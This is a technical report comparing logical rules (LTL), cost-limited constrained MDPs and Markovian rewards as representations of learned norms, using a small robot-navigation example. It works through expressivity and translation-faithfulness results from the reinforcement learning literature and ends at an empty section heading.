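# Translating logical rules, cost functions and rewards into a common form for comparing learned norms

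## What do rules, cost functions and rewards each say about a norm?

A norm is a standard that marks some behaviour as required, forbidden or permitted, such as a traffic law or the custom of queuing. In norm learning, a program observes people, robots or simulated agents and infers which norms they follow, so that a machine can follow them too. Some of these programs return a rule in a formal logic, some a cost function with a limit on the total cost, and some a reward function. Comparing how well the programs have learned a norm requires converting their outputs into a common form, and the conversion can change the norm.

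The formats come from different traditions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis on norm-following agents, describes two of them. The top-down tradition starts from deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Its rules are transparent but hard to apply in large and uncertain environments. In the bottom-up tradition, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a penalty when it does something prohibited. This approach copes better with complex environments but gives no guarantee of what the agent has learned.

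### The environment, the policy and the labels

Work on all three formats mostly uses the same model of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states) and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

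A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ depends on the current state alone, while a general policy may depend on the whole history, a distinction that *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) draws before turning to norms. A stationary policy and the environment together fix how likely each trajectory is:

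$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by trial and error, the objective is usually a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a number for each transition. The agent should maximise the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many textbooks put the reward inside the MDP. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart: the environment is everything except the reward and the discount factor, and an objective is anything that ranks the policies available in that environment. Their separation suits norms well, since one can then hold the building fixed and swap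 one format of norm for another.

The building in question, for the rest of this report, is a small one. A robot starts at the entrance. It goes through either a laboratory or a corridor to a hall, and from the hall to either a kitchen or a store, where the run ends. Every move succeeds. The norm forbids the kitchen after the laboratory, perhaps because the robot may carry something unpleasant on its wheels. There are four paths:

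- laboratory, hall, kitchen (forbidden)
- laboratory, hall, store
- corridor, hall, kitchen
- corridor, hall, store

The hall is a single state, whichever way the robot came in. A stationary policy for this building therefore has two parameters, the probability $p$ of choosing the laboratory at the entrance and the probability $k$ of choosing the kitchen in the hall. The robot takes the forbidden path with probability $pk$. A policy with access to the history can use different values of $k$ after the laboratory and after the corridor.

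Norms usually refer to things like kitchens and laboratories rather than to numbered states. A labelling function connects the two by giving the set of named facts, or labels, that hold at each point. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) attaches labels to states, while *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches them to transitions. Someone has to provide the labels, and Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a real robot would have to extract them from its sensors. They reply that reward learners tend to depend on hand-chosen features in much the same way.

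### The rule: true or false of a whole trajectory

The usual language for rules about sequences is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It adds four operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if … then":

- $\mathbf{X}\,a$ (next): $a$ holds at the next step
- $\mathbf{F}\,a$ (eventually): $a$ holds now or at some later step
- $\mathbf{G}\,a$ (always): $a$ holds now and at every later step
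- $a\,\mathbf{U}\,b$ (until): $b$ holds at some point, and $a$ holds at every step before it

The norm of the example becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{laboratory} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{kitchen}).$$

The formula means that whenever the robot is in the laboratory, it is out of the kitchen from then on. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference list of templates from Specification Patterns, includes this standard form for requiring that one thing never happen after another has happened. The formula is false of the first path and true of the other three.

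LTL was originally defined for infinite sequences, but a robot's run ends. LTLf, the variant for finite sequences, differs mainly at the end of the run. Under the definition in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), $\mathbf{X}\,a$ is false at the last step because there is no next step, and an "eventually" formula is true only if its condition holds by the end of the run.

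Small changes in how a rule is written can change which behavior it allows. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), which collects 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature, gives the example of instructing a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might well write $\mathbf{F}(\textit{kitchen} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{office})$. But that formula is also true of a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. To exclude this, one has to add $\neg\textit{office}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{kitchen}$.

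Two formulas can also look different but describe the same behaviour. Roy and Huang call formulas equivalent when they are true of exactly the same sequences. They also define a weaker equivalence that considers only the sequences an environment allows. "Never visit both the laboratory and the kitchen" is equivalent to the example's norm in this weaker sense, because nobody in this building can reach the laboratory from the kitchen. If there were a door between the two rooms, the norms would no longer be equivalent.

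A formula is true or false of one trajectory, but a policy produces many. Researchers therefore usually rank policies by the probability that the formula is true, as Subramani and colleagues do. In the example, that probability is $1 - pk$ for a stationary policy. A truth value doesn't show how bad a violation is, so some researchers add a measure of severity. Kasenberg and colleagues use a violation cost, which is the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted from the trajectory for the rest to satisfy the rule. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use a robustness function, which is large and positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula by a wide margin and large and negative when it violates the formula badly.

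### The cost limit: a bound on an expected total

A constrained MDP keeps the norm separate from the task. The task has its reward $r$, and the norm has a cost function $c$ and a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

A natural attempt to encode the example is to assign a cost of 1 each to entering the laboratory and entering the kitchen, and set the limit at 1. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$, which is harmless in a run of three moves), the forbidden path has a total cost of 2 and every other path has a total cost of at most 1.

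The limit, however, applies to the expected cost. For a stationary policy, this means $p + k \le 1$. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the entrance and again in the hall has an expected cost of exactly 1, so it respects the limit, yet it takes the forbidden path on a quarter of its runs. The format works this way in general. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a temperature ceiling in an industrial process, where individual breaches remain possible and the guarantee covers only the average over many runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes such a limit from requiring the agent to be safe at every step, and from requiring the probability of a wholly safe run to reach some threshold, such as 99 per cent.

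Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft when the limit is higher. With the costs above, a limit of zero would forbid both the laboratory and the kitchen. Liu and colleagues also describe costs on whole trajectories, which need not be sums of costs per step. For example, any trajectory that breaks the LTL rule could have a cost of 1, with the limit set at zero. Cho and colleagues do this, which puts a logical rule inside the constrained MDP.

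*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit must be on the same scale as the total it bounds, yet many benchmark tasks state it as an undiscounted sum per episode while the theory uses a discounted one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the forbidden path has a total cost of $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, and the kitchen adds less than the laboratory because it comes two steps later. A limit of 1 therefore allows different policies than it would without discounting.

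### The reward: everything on one scale

A reward function combines the numbers for the task and the numbers for the norm and gives only their sum, so it doesn't represent the norm separately. A Markovian reward also assigns a number to each transition regardless of what happened earlier. The building has six transitions, so a Markovian reward for it is a list of six numbers.

The natural way to turn the costs into rewards is to negate them, which gives −1 for entering the laboratory, −1 for entering the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The forbidden path then has the lowest return. But these rewards also rank the three permitted paths, with corridor and store highest, although the norm does not distinguish among them. Now suppose that the task gives a reward of 3 for a delivery to the kitchen, and that going through the laboratory saves time worth 2.

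| Path | LTL rule | Total cost | Return, penalties only | Return with task payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| laboratory, hall, kitchen | false | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| laboratory, hall, store | true | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| corridor, hall, kitchen | true | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| corridor, hall, store | true | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the rewards included, the forbidden path is the best one. In this format a norm is a penalty, and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. There is also a problem that a larger penalty doesn't fix: the move from hall to kitchen gets the same reward whichever way the robot came. Toro Icarte and colleagues address this with reward machines, which let the reward depend on a finite summary of the past.

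### Which learners return which format

Rules can be learned through several kinds of search. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses genetic programming to look for short LTL formulas that the observed agent obeys much better than an agent acting at random would. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) looks for the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones, allowing for a few recording errors in each run. Roy and Huang's program keeps a pool of candidate formulas, finds a sequence that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable. For a delivery robot that must drop off each object before picking up the next, the program found the right formula after 16 answers and one hint in plain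 language, or 20 answers without the hint.

Cost functions come from inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the constraints behind demonstrations and usually takes the reward as known. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) study this setting, with visible rewards and hidden costs, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers fix the reward because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. Even with the reward fixed, several constraints usually fit the demonstrations.

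*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the reward function $r(s,a)$ from expert demonstrations. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead returns a degree of belief in each rule on a list of candidates.

### Why the raw outputs cannot be scored side by side

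Suppose three learners have watched the robot, and one returns the formula, another the costs with their limit, and the third the six rewards. Roy and Huang measure a formula's error as the probability that it disagrees with the true formula about a randomly drawn sequence. Applying this measure to the rewards would require knowing whether a return of −1 counts as "true", which the reward function doesn't specify. Comparing the numbers directly is no better, because two learners can return quite different numbers for the same norm. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and doubling every cost together with the limit leaves the same policies allowed.

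Rules have a milder version of the problem. The Bayesian learner inferred most of the norms in its simulated society within 300 steps, but its precision, the share of its inferred norms that were on the true list, was mostly low, partly because it also inferred rules that overlapped logically with others. Counting matching rules penalises an extra rule even when it follows from a correct one and forbids nothing new.

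Even when a constraint and a penalty explain the same demonstrations, they can lead to different behaviour in another environment. Liu and colleagues give a case with two routes, a short one worth 10 that passes through a certain state and a longer one worth 9 that avoids it. The expert always takes the longer one. A constraint that forbids entering that state explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the short route's value to 8.5. In an environment where the longer route is worth only 8, the constrained agent still takes it, but the penalised agent takes the short route because 8.5 is more than 8.

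Kasenberg and colleagues compared norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning by turning what each learner returned into a policy and judging the policy's behaviour, rather than by comparing formulas with reward functions directly. When the demonstrator followed a norm, they counted the reward learner's wrong actions, and when the demonstrator maximised a reward, they measured how much reward the norm learner collected. Both measurements are reasonable, but they are in different units, so they cannot be added into a single score.

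## What must a translation preserve to be faithful?

Converting every learner's output into one format would provide a single unit of measurement, as long as the conversion doesn't change the norm. Researchers usually check this by looking at policies, because objectives that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. They disagree about how much of that behaviour a translation must preserve.

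### Optimal policies, near-optimal policies and orderings

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define the least demanding standard. Write $\varphi$ for the original objective, $\varphi'$ for its translation, and $\Pi_{\text{opt}}(M,\varphi)$ for the set of policies that are optimal for $\varphi$ in the MDP $M$. The translation preserves optimality if

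$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(M,\varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(M,\varphi).$$

Any optimal policy for the translation is then also optimal for the original. The reverse need not hold, so the translation may exclude some policies that were optimal under the original. In the robot's building, the penalties of −1 for the laboratory and −1 for the kitchen pass this test because their only optimal policy, taking the corridor and then the store, never breaks the norm.

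Learning algorithms rarely find an exactly optimal policy, so Alur and colleagues add a stronger standard than optimality preservation, called robustness. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A translation is robust if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $\varepsilon' > 0$ such that every $\varepsilon'$-optimal policy for $\varphi'$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal for $\varphi$. The translation into penalties is robust in the building, at least for stationary policies. For example, if the return is within 0.2 of the best, then $p + k \le 0.2$, and the probability $pk$ of taking the forbidden path is at most 0.01.

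When runs never end, a translation can meet one standard and fail the other. Subramani and colleagues use an environment that amounts to a room with a one-way door. Suppose the norm is never to leave, and a policy leaves with probability $\alpha$ at each step. For any $\alpha$ above zero the robot is certain to leave eventually, so the probability of obeying the norm is 1 when $\alpha = 0$ and 0 otherwise. If the norm is translated into a reward of 1 for each step in the room, with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever earns 10 and leaving with probability 0.001 per step earns about 9.91. The best policy is still to stay, but the second policy is certain to break the norm even though its return is within one per cent of the best.

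(Alur and colleagues also apply the word "robust" to objectives. An objective is robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model of the environment is still nearly optimal in the true one. Discounted rewards have this property, and even simple safety rules can lack it.)

Subramani and colleagues use a different standard, under which a translation must preserve the whole policy ordering. One policy must be at least as good as another under the translation exactly when it is under the original. They argue that training often stops short of the optimum, and that an objective that ranks all policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful training signal than one that only has the right optimum. The penalties fail this test because they rank "corridor, then store" above "laboratory, then store", which are tied under the norm.

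Preserving the ordering of policies also preserves the set of optimal policies, so it is a stricter test than optimality preservation. It does not guarantee robustness, because an ordering leaves out how far apart the policies' scores are. In the room with the one-way door, suppose one score is $1-\alpha$, and another is 1 for staying and $(1-\alpha)/2$ for any policy that might leave. Both scores rank the policies identically, but a policy with a tiny positive $\alpha$ is nearly optimal under the first and gets less than half the maximum under the second.

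An intermediate standard, which Subramani and colleagues attribute to David Abel and others, requires a translation to preserve only the set of acceptable policies, meaning those above some cut-off. An ordering of policies contains strictly more information than this set. If a norm only separates the permitted from the forbidden, the acceptable set may be all that a translation needs to preserve, so a translation that changes the ordering has not necessarily damaged the norm.

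### One environment or every environment

A translation that works in one environment may fail in another, so Alur and colleagues require more than the inclusion above. The translation may depend on the states, actions, starting state, labels and original objective, but not on the transition probabilities, and the inclusion must hold whatever those probabilities are. They call a computable function that meets this requirement an optimality-preserving specification translation. The requirement fits reinforcement learning, where the learner can try actions in a simulator but does not know its transition probabilities.

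The penalties fail this version of the test. In this example, the rooms and actions stay the same, but the actions have different results. Heading for the corridor now takes the robot to the laboratory instead, and heading for the store takes it to the kitchen instead, each with a probability of one in five. The action that used to lead to the laboratory now leads straight to the kitchen. A robot that aims for the corridor and then the store has an expected penalty of 0.4 and breaks the norm on 4 per cent of its runs. A robot that goes straight to the kitchen has a penalty of 1 but never breaks the norm. Maximising the reward therefore means aiming for the corridor, even though going straight to the kitchen is better under the norm.

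Which version matters depends on the purpose. Someone who scores learners in a test environment they built knows its transition probabilities and can tailor the translation to them. The resulting score is weak evidence about other environments. For example, the constraint and the penalty of Liu and colleagues agreed on two routes until one route lost some of its value. Several published translations from LTL fall between the two versions. They are correct once a parameter, such as the discount factor, passes a threshold, but that threshold depends on the unknown probabilities.

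### Translations that change the environment

Some translations cannot work inside the original MDP because it does not contain enough information. For these cases, Alur and colleagues define a sampling-based reduction, which produces a new MDP $\bar M$, a new objective for it, and a function $f$ that turns each policy for $\bar M$ into a policy for the original MDP. The reduction preserves optimality if $f$ turns every optimal policy for $\bar M$ into an optimal policy for the original.

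The new MDP must be one that a person can run with only a simulator of the old one. Each new state $\bar s$ therefore contains an old state $\beta(\bar s)$. At each step, either the new MDP moves on its own and the old state stays put, or the simulator carries out an old action and the new MDP moves to a state that contains the result:

$$\bar P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \bar a) = q_1(\bar s' \mid \bar s,\bar a) + \sum_{a} \alpha(a \mid \bar s,\bar a)\; q_2(\bar s' \mid \bar s,\bar a,a)\; P(\beta(\bar s') \mid \beta(\bar s), a)$$

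Here $q_1$ is the probability of moving without the simulator, $\alpha$ is the distribution from which the old action $a$ is drawn, and $q_2$ distributes the remaining probability over the new states that contain the simulator's result. None of the three may depend on $P$. Alur and colleagues call such a reduction step-wise because each new step contains at most one old step.

The product MDP is the simplest case. For the robot, it splits the hall into two states, "hall, laboratory visited" and "hall, laboratory not visited", and only the move from "hall, laboratory visited" to the kitchen has a penalty. The function $f$ returns a policy for the real building that remembers whether the robot has been in the laboratory. Here $q_1$ is zero, and every policy has the same value before and after translation.

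Another of their reductions does use $q_1$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.45 in one room and 0.9 everywhere else. We can replace both with a single factor of 0.9 by adding a dead end with no rewards. A move from that room then leads to the dead end half the time, and its reward doubles the rest of the time, so every policy keeps its value.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea of a preserved ranking to cases where agents and environments both change. They imagine someone who has agents built for one framework and wants to use them in the environments of another. Agents $\pi$ and $\rho$ become $\pi^*$ and $\rho^*$, and each target environment $\mu$ has a counterpart $\mu_*$ in the old framework. With $V$ and $\bar V$ for expected total reward in the old and new frameworks, faithfulness means that

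$$\bar V^{\pi^*}_{\mu} < \bar V^{\rho^*}_{\mu} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad V^{\pi}_{\mu_*} < V^{\rho}_{\mu_*}.$$

Two further conditions exclude mappings that make everything equal. Alexander and Pedersen prove that faithful mappings can be chained, so a translation with several stages is faithful if each stage is. They also show that no faithful mapping exists between certain frameworks with deterministic agents or environments and others with random ones, although most researchers treat that difference as a detail.

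### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

Subramani and colleagues study 17 formats and determine, for all 289 ordered pairs (counting each format with itself), whether a faithful translation exists. They use the policy ordering as their standard, so one format can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can.

This test is stricter about policies than that of Alur and colleagues, but more lenient about environments. The translator may choose a different reward for each set of transition probabilities, as long as the states stay the same. A negative result therefore means that even knowing the environment completely would not help.

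These are the formats that matter most for norms:

| Format | Value of a policy |
| --- | --- |
| Markovian reward | expected discounted return |
| Reward machine | expected discounted return, with rewards that depend on the machine's state |
| Limit-average reward | long-run average of a Markovian reward |
| LTL | probability that the formula is true |
| Regularised reward | expected discounted return minus a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities |
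| Function of trajectories | expected value of any score $f(\tau)$ |
| Outer nonlinear reward | any function $f(J)$ of one expected discounted return |
| Outer multi-objective | any function $f(J_1,\dots,J_k)$ of several expected discounted returns |
| Generalised outer multi-objective | any ordering of the lists $(J_1,\dots,J_k)$ |

A function of trajectories can express Markovian rewards, reward machines, limit averages and LTL, because each of them gives every trajectory a number and takes the expected value. Logical rules and rewards therefore already have a common form in principle, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formats, including this one, in general. Among less expressive formats, reward machines, LTL, limit averages, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards can each express an ordering that none of the other four can.

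### Why one format cannot stand in for another

The room with the one-way door shows that LTL can express an ordering that discounted rewards cannot. The rule "never leave" ranks the policy that always stays above all the others, which tie. Suppose a reward machine gave the same value to every policy with $\alpha > 0$. With discounting, rewards after some late step hardly count, and before that step a tiny $\alpha$ hardly changes what happens. The value is therefore continuous as $\alpha$ goes to zero, so the policy that always stays would get the same value as the rest instead of a higher one. A Markovian reward has the same limitation. LTL and limit averages can express the rule because their values can jump at $\alpha = 0$.

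Conversely, a Markovian reward can express rankings that no LTL formula can, because a formula is only ever true or false of a trajectory. Suppose policies A, B and C each produce a single certain trajectory. Ranking A above B requires the formula to be false of B's trajectory, but ranking B above C requires it to be true. A Markovian reward can produce this ranking by assigning 1, 0 and −1. LTL therefore cannot fully represent the severity of norm violations. When outcomes are certain, no formula can rank a harmless act above a minor violation and a minor violation above a grave one. LTL can make finer distinctions between policies that act at random, but only through the probability of a violation.

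Limit averages fail for a simpler reason. If two policies differ for a few steps and then do the same thing forever, the early difference disappears from the average. If the robot stays in its last room forever, a limit-average Markovian reward depends only on whether that room is the kitchen or the store, so the visit to the laboratory makes no difference. The visit does count under both LTL and discounted rewards.

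The remaining result is that an expected score over trajectories cannot always express a probability threshold. Suppose there is a single choice between outcomes A and B, and the objective requires only that A have a probability of at least one half. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the scores of the two trajectories. Always choosing A must beat always choosing B, so $f_A > f_B$. But tossing a fair coin is as good as always choosing A, so $f_A = \tfrac12 f_A + \tfrac12 f_B$, which gives $f_A = f_B$. No score satisfies both conditions, because an expected score always improves as the better outcome becomes more likely.

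### Where a cost limit falls

The constrained MDP is not one of the 17 formats, but its place among them follows from the definitions. A cost limit alone, without a task, divides policies into those with an expected cost of at most $b$ and the rest. This is an outer nonlinear reward with reward $-c$ and a function $f$ that is 1 for values of at least $-b$ and 0 for lower ones. The threshold example is a cost limit, with a cost of 1 for outcome B and a limit of one half, so the same proof shows that no Markovian reward, reward machine, LTL formula or limit average produces its ordering.

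The problem remains when the limit is zero. Always choosing A is then acceptable, and all other policies are equally unacceptable. The coin toss must therefore tie with always choosing B, which again forces $f_A = f_B$. But a reward can replace a hard limit of zero under the weaker test, because the policies that minimise the expected cost are exactly those that respect the limit.

Adding the task gives two numbers for each policy, its expected reward $J_r$ and its expected cost $J_c$. The constrained MDP determines which policy is best but not how to rank the policies that exceed the cost limit $b$. If they all tie for last place, a single function can represent the ranking. It equals $J_r$ when $J_c \le b$, and otherwise a constant below any attainable reward. This is an outer multi-objective format. If the policies over the limit are instead ranked by cost, with reward breaking ties, no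 real-valued function can represent the ranking when costs vary continuously and each cost is compatible with several rewards. Each cost level would need its own non-overlapping interval of values, and each interval would contain a different rational number. But there are uncountably many cost levels and only countably many rational numbers. Such a ranking needs the generalised format.

These placements agree with *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single Markovian reward to express a task with several objectives. Most such tasks do not meet these conditions.

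Cost limits also cannot express some norms. Subramani and colleagues cite a result by Shuwa Miura that even several bounds on expected rewards cannot pick out every set of acceptable policies. In the building example, any Markovian cost has an expected total of the form $up + vk + w$ for a stationary policy, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are constants. If a limit allows both "laboratory, then store" ($p=1$, $k=0$) and "corridor, then kitchen" ($p=0$, $k=1$), it also allows the coin-tossing robot with $p = k = \tfrac12$, which sometimes breaks the norm. Adding more limits doesn't help, because any limit that allows the first two policies also allows the third.

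Threshold objectives conflict with a classic result about choice under risk, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but this seems a weak objection to them for norms. An emissions cap, for instance, is designed so that how far below it a factory stays makes no difference. By the theorem, any ranking of probability distributions over finitely many trajectories that is not by expected score must violate at least one of the theorem's axioms. The threshold example violates independence, which implies that if A is better than B, A is also better than an even chance of A or B. Subramani and colleagues leave open how much this should count against such objectives.

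### Policies with a memory

The study assumes finitely many states and actions, a constant discount factor and stationary policies. Some of its equivalences also require things no real program has, such as numbers of unlimited precision or a separate reward function for every transition. Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. Several of their positive results do not extend to policies with memory. The negative results do, because an ordering that cannot be expressed over some policies still cannot be expressed when more are added.

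This matters for norms about the past. With stationary policies, the outer multi-objective format expresses the robot's norm exactly. Let $J_1$ be the probability $p$ of visiting the laboratory and $J_2$ the probability $k$ of visiting the kitchen (leaving discounting aside), and take $f = 1 - J_1J_2$. Suppose instead that two robots have a memory and each tosses a coin at the entrance. One goes to the kitchen only if it came through the corridor, and the other only if it came through the laboratory. Each of the six transitions has a probability of one half for both robots, so every Markovian cost has the same expected total for both. No cost limit or function of such totals can therefore distinguish them, although one robot never breaks the norm and the other breaks it on half its runs. A reward machine can easily distinguish them, even though the ranking for stationary policies puts reward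 machines near the bottom and the generalised multi-objective format, which fails here, near the top. In Subramani and colleagues' table for policies with a memory, many entries are still unknown.

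## Which norms about the past can a Markovian reward not express?

A Markovian reward pays the same for the move from the hall to the kitchen whichever way the robot came. This limits how it can rank the four paths. Let $x_L$ be everything the robot earns on its way to the hall through the laboratory, and $x_C$ the same for the corridor. Let $y_K$ and $y_S$ be what it earns for the last move, to the kitchen or to the store, with any discounting included. Each path's return $G$ is then one $x$ plus one $y$. Writing LK for "laboratory, hall, kitchen" and so on, we get

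$$G(LK) + G(CS) = x_L + x_C + y_K + y_S = G(LS) + G(CK).$$

The norm treats the three permitted paths, LS, CK and CS, alike. But if all three have the return $v$, the equation implies that LK also has the return $v$, so no choice of the six rewards makes only the permitted paths optimal.

A reward can still rank the forbidden path last, but only by penalising permitted visits. LK falls below LS only if $y_K < y_S$, which also puts CK below CS. Similarly, LK falls below CK only if $x_L < x_C$, which also puts LS below CS. To keep the forbidden path at least 10 below every permitted one, the reward has to penalise each visit to the laboratory or the kitchen by at least 10.

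These charges become a serious problem once the robot has work to do in both rooms. Suppose that LS and CK should each rank above CS, where the robot does nothing useful. Rearranging the equation gives

$$G(LK) = G(CK) + \big[G(LS) - G(CS)\big].$$

The bracketed term is positive, so the forbidden path beats CK, and it beats LS by the same argument. Any Markovian reward that makes each visit worthwhile on its own therefore makes the forbidden path the best of the four.

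"Visit exactly one of the laboratory and the kitchen" is even harder to express. It permits LS and CK and forbids LK and CS. By the first equation, the two permitted paths have the same combined return as the two forbidden ones, so even a reward that penalises permitted visits cannot give both permitted paths higher returns than both forbidden ones.

Discounting does not help either. The robot reaches the hall at the same step on both routes, so the discount factor shrinks the last reward equally and the equation holds for every $\gamma$. If the corridor took three steps longer, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty for entering the kitchen would count for only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ times as much after the corridor as after the laboratory. But for the permitted paths to tie under the original norm, the penalty after the corridor would have to be zero, and under "exactly one" it would have to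 change sign.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. A two-state version of "exactly one" is an example for all three, even if the designer may also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

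The strict reading of a set of acceptable policies requires them all to tie for the best return, while the loose reading only requires their returns to exceed a cut-off that no unacceptable policy reaches. The building's original norm fails the strict reading but passes the loose one, and Abel and colleagues use a similar example to show that the readings differ. The "exactly one" norm fails both. The loose reading may be enough for a norm that stands alone, but the example of the robot with work in both rooms shows how little it guarantees when someone adds a task.

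Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and return one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$. The policy's return is $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is linear in the unknown rewards.
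2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. If the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat every other unacceptable policy too.
3. Require all acceptable policies to tie, and use linear programming to find the rewards that put them above the fringe by the largest margin $\varepsilon$.
4. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise no Markovian reward expresses the task.

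In the building, the fringe is the single policy that takes the forbidden path. The ties force its return to equal the other policies' returns, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the algorithm correctly reports failure. Anyone building a test for norm learners could run this check first to see whether a reward learner could represent the true norm at all.

The check runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list of policies, but that list can grow exponentially with the number of states. A version of the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only finitely many values. Even if a task is expressible in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

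To measure how often tasks fail the check, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. Random sets of policies are not much like human norms, so the percentages are weak evidence about real cases. The trend is more informative, because a norm such as "exactly one" permits policies that differ in several states at once.

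### Norms that need a memory to obey

A robot without memory can obey both of the norms above, for instance by always taking the laboratory and then the store. Other norms require memory even to obey. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a grid in which an agent must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. In one run, the agent starts in the cell beside the machine, steps left to reach it, steps right into the starting cell, and then goes down to the office. In that cell, the agent should move left before it gets the coffee and down afterwards. A stationary policy can make both moves only by choosing between them at random, which wastes time and would risk missing a deadline.

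In a finite environment, every discounted Markovian reward has at least one stationary optimal policy. So if every policy that best satisfies a norm needs memory, no such reward can preserve optimality.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for limit averages. In its example, the norm is that a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL this is $(\neg p)\ \mathbf{U}\ (p \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg p)$, where $p$ means that the car arrives at the station. There are two states, the road and the station. On the road, action $a$ keeps the car where it is and action $b$ takes it to the station. From the station, $b$ takes it back to the road. All transitions are deterministic. Suppose there is a Markovian reward $R$ whose optimal policies all obey the norm.

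1. The car can obey the norm with certainty, by staying on the road for a while, visiting the station once, returning, and staying on the road forever. Every optimal policy for $R$ must therefore behave like this.
2. The visit takes two steps of an infinite run, so it disappears from the average. The policy's limit-average reward is $R(\text{road}, a, \text{road})$.
3. A car that never leaves the road has exactly the same average, so it is optimal too.
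4. But that car never visits the station and so never obeys the norm, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities, so it is stronger than the usual complaint that the designer doesn't know them. Discounted Markovian rewards can't express the norm either. For any such reward, some stationary policy is optimal, but a stationary policy sends the car to the station either never or again and again, so it obeys the norm with probability zero. A reward machine that counts visits as none, one, or more than one can express the norm, and Le and colleagues prove that reward machines with limit averages can express every LTL rule.

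### Objectives that are not weighted sums

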